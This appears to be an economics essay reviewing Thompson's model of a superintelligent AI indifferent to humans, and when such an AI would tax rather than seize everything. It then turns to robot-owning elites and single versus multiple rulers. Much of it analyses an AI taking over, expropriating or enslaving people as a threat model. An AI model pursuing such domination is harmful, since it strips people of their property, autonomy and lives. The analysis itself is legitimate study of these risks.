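*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies Olson's reasoning to a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. The algebra is the same for a human ruler who is equally indifferent.

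As long as people can punish theft at a lower cost than putting up with it, the AI trades honestly. Thompson then removes that protection. The AI can now take everything at once, worth S, but will get only s in each later year. Or it can take a moderate amount, T, every year. If it values each year at δ times the one before, moderation pays when:

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

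The same condition applies whether or not there are rival AIs. If there are rivals, s falls because people flee to a territory where the local AI takes less, and if there are none, it falls because people stay but produce less, since they expect to lose what they produce.

Suppose S is 100 and T is 40. If people flee and this reduces later takings to 10, the AI holds back when δ is at least 0.67. If people can't flee and discouragement reduces later takings only to 30, δ has to be at least 0.86. With these invented numbers, a monopolist must be more patient than an AI with rivals to stop short of taking everything.

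Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. A human ruler may be less patient. If he values each year at 0.95 of the previous one but has a 15 per cent yearly risk of losing power, his effective discount factor, δ, is 0.81, and as a monopolist he would take everything. If machines reduced that risk to 1 per cent, his δ would rise to 0.94 and he would collect taxes instead.

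In Thompson's model, people have some protection even from an AI that has only one chance to rob them, because they can produce just enough to live on and demand payment in advance for anything more. If their extra output would be worth 20 to the AI, and it could earn 12 by ignoring them, it pays as long as it values goods delivered later at least 60 per cent as much as goods delivered now. Thompson bases this case on Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

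A ruler might also limit its own power by promising a maximum tax rate so that people will invest more. If the ruler's robots obeyed every order, that promise would be hard to believe because the ruler could cancel it the next day. It would be more credible if the robots refused orders to break it and the ruler could not reprogram them.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. He argues that even an AI that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education if this increased their output. But an interest in people's total output doesn't protect any one person who is easy to replace. In the Caribbean sugar colonies, enslaved workers were valuable to the planters, but many planters worked them to death and bought replacements.

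### When people's output is worth very little

The condition for moderation doesn't change if people's output loses almost all its value. If S, T and s fall from 100, 40 and 30 to 1, 0.4 and 0.3, the ruler still prefers taxes when δ is at least 0.86. Taken literally, this means a patient ruler would keep taxing people however little they produced.

But the calculation leaves out the land and energy that people use. Suppose robots could use one person's share to produce goods worth 10 a year. A person who pays 15 a year in tax is worth keeping, because the ruler gains 5. If competition from robots cuts the tax to 7.5, the ruler loses 2.5 a year on each person it keeps.

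Thompson responds to the general worry with comparative advantage, arguing, as Salib and Goldstein do, that an AI could gain by leaving some jobs to people even if it did them better. This may guarantee people some useful work, but not that it will pay enough to keep them alive. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still do some work, but it was often no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

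The protection that rivals offer would also disappear. In Thompson's model, rival AIs take people in because they can profit from those people's output. If each newcomer instead cost a ruler 2.5 a year, rivals would close their borders. Threatening to stop work would be equally useless against rulers who didn't need people's labour.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, and that worse harm would give them more reason to find the money. That is true, but people who own nothing could not pay.

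Carvalho thinks even people's comparative advantage could vanish, because their abilities might decline while machines improved. Someone who lets AI do one kind of task may get worse at others that draw on the same skills. Young people also learn from parents, colleagues and neighbours, so where few adults worked, there would be fewer people to teach them skills and good habits. He thinks the closest precedent may be the damage that colonial rule did to indigenous societies. Eventually, replacing people could take less energy than keeping them, even in the jobs they did best.

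In Carvalho's darkest scenario, robots serve a tiny elite and the rest of humanity has been eliminated. He explains why the elite would have no economic reason to help other people, but doesn't show that it would want to kill them. Giving 8 billion people $10,000 a year would cost $80 trillion, roughly 70 per cent of current world output. If robots increased output a hundredfold, the same payments would cost less than 1 per cent of it. A mildly kind ruler could afford that, but people's lives would depend entirely on him staying kind.

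### Several owners or one

If only an owner's kindness protects everyone else, having several owners makes it more likely that at least one is kind. Suppose each owner independently has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to support people who own nothing. The chance that at least one is willing rises to 41 per cent with five owners and 88 per cent with twenty. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because owners who rose through the same companies or armies might have similar values.

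Rivalry would also put generous owners at a disadvantage. Under Hirshleifer's contest rule with decisiveness of 0.9, an owner who funded charity by devoting a share of its resources to fighting that was a tenth smaller than its rival's share would eventually have only 39 per cent of the rival's resources. A single ruler could give away the same amount without falling behind anyone. People who own nothing might be more likely to find a generous owner if there were several, but that owner would be more likely to survive without rivals.

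The case for a single ruler is stronger when war is likely. People without armies would be exposed to the fighting and would gain nothing from the resources that rival owners spent on weapons. If rivalry carried a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of a war that killed everyone, the risk over a century would be 39 per cent. Many people would accept a mediocre ruler to avoid that. A single ruler might not remove the risk completely, since a disputed succession could split the robot army and start a civil war.

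Caplan warns that using world government to deal with global catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism, which he considers a greater danger. The safety of a world government, like that of an all-powerful treaty enforcer, would depend on the people who gave it orders.

A single ruler's moral mistakes could also last much longer. In 1700, powerful people in many societies accepted slavery. If one of them had ruled the world with machines that preserved his values, slavery might never have ended. It was abolished partly because enslaved people revolted, campaigners persuaded voters and governments, and countries that had already abolished it put pressure on others. A single ruler could seek out critics, but nobody could make him listen, and everyone around him would depend on his favour.

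More owners also increase the chance that one of them would do something disastrous. If one owner in a hundred would rather destroy the world than lose power, the chance of having at least one such owner is 1 per cent with a single ruler and 18 per cent with twenty owners. That is a serious argument against having many owners with world-destroying weapons, though the others could try to deter or disarm the dangerous one. Several owners could later agree to create a single authority if their rivalry became too dangerous, but the subjects of a single ruler could not bring back several owners unless the ruler let them or lost control of the machines.
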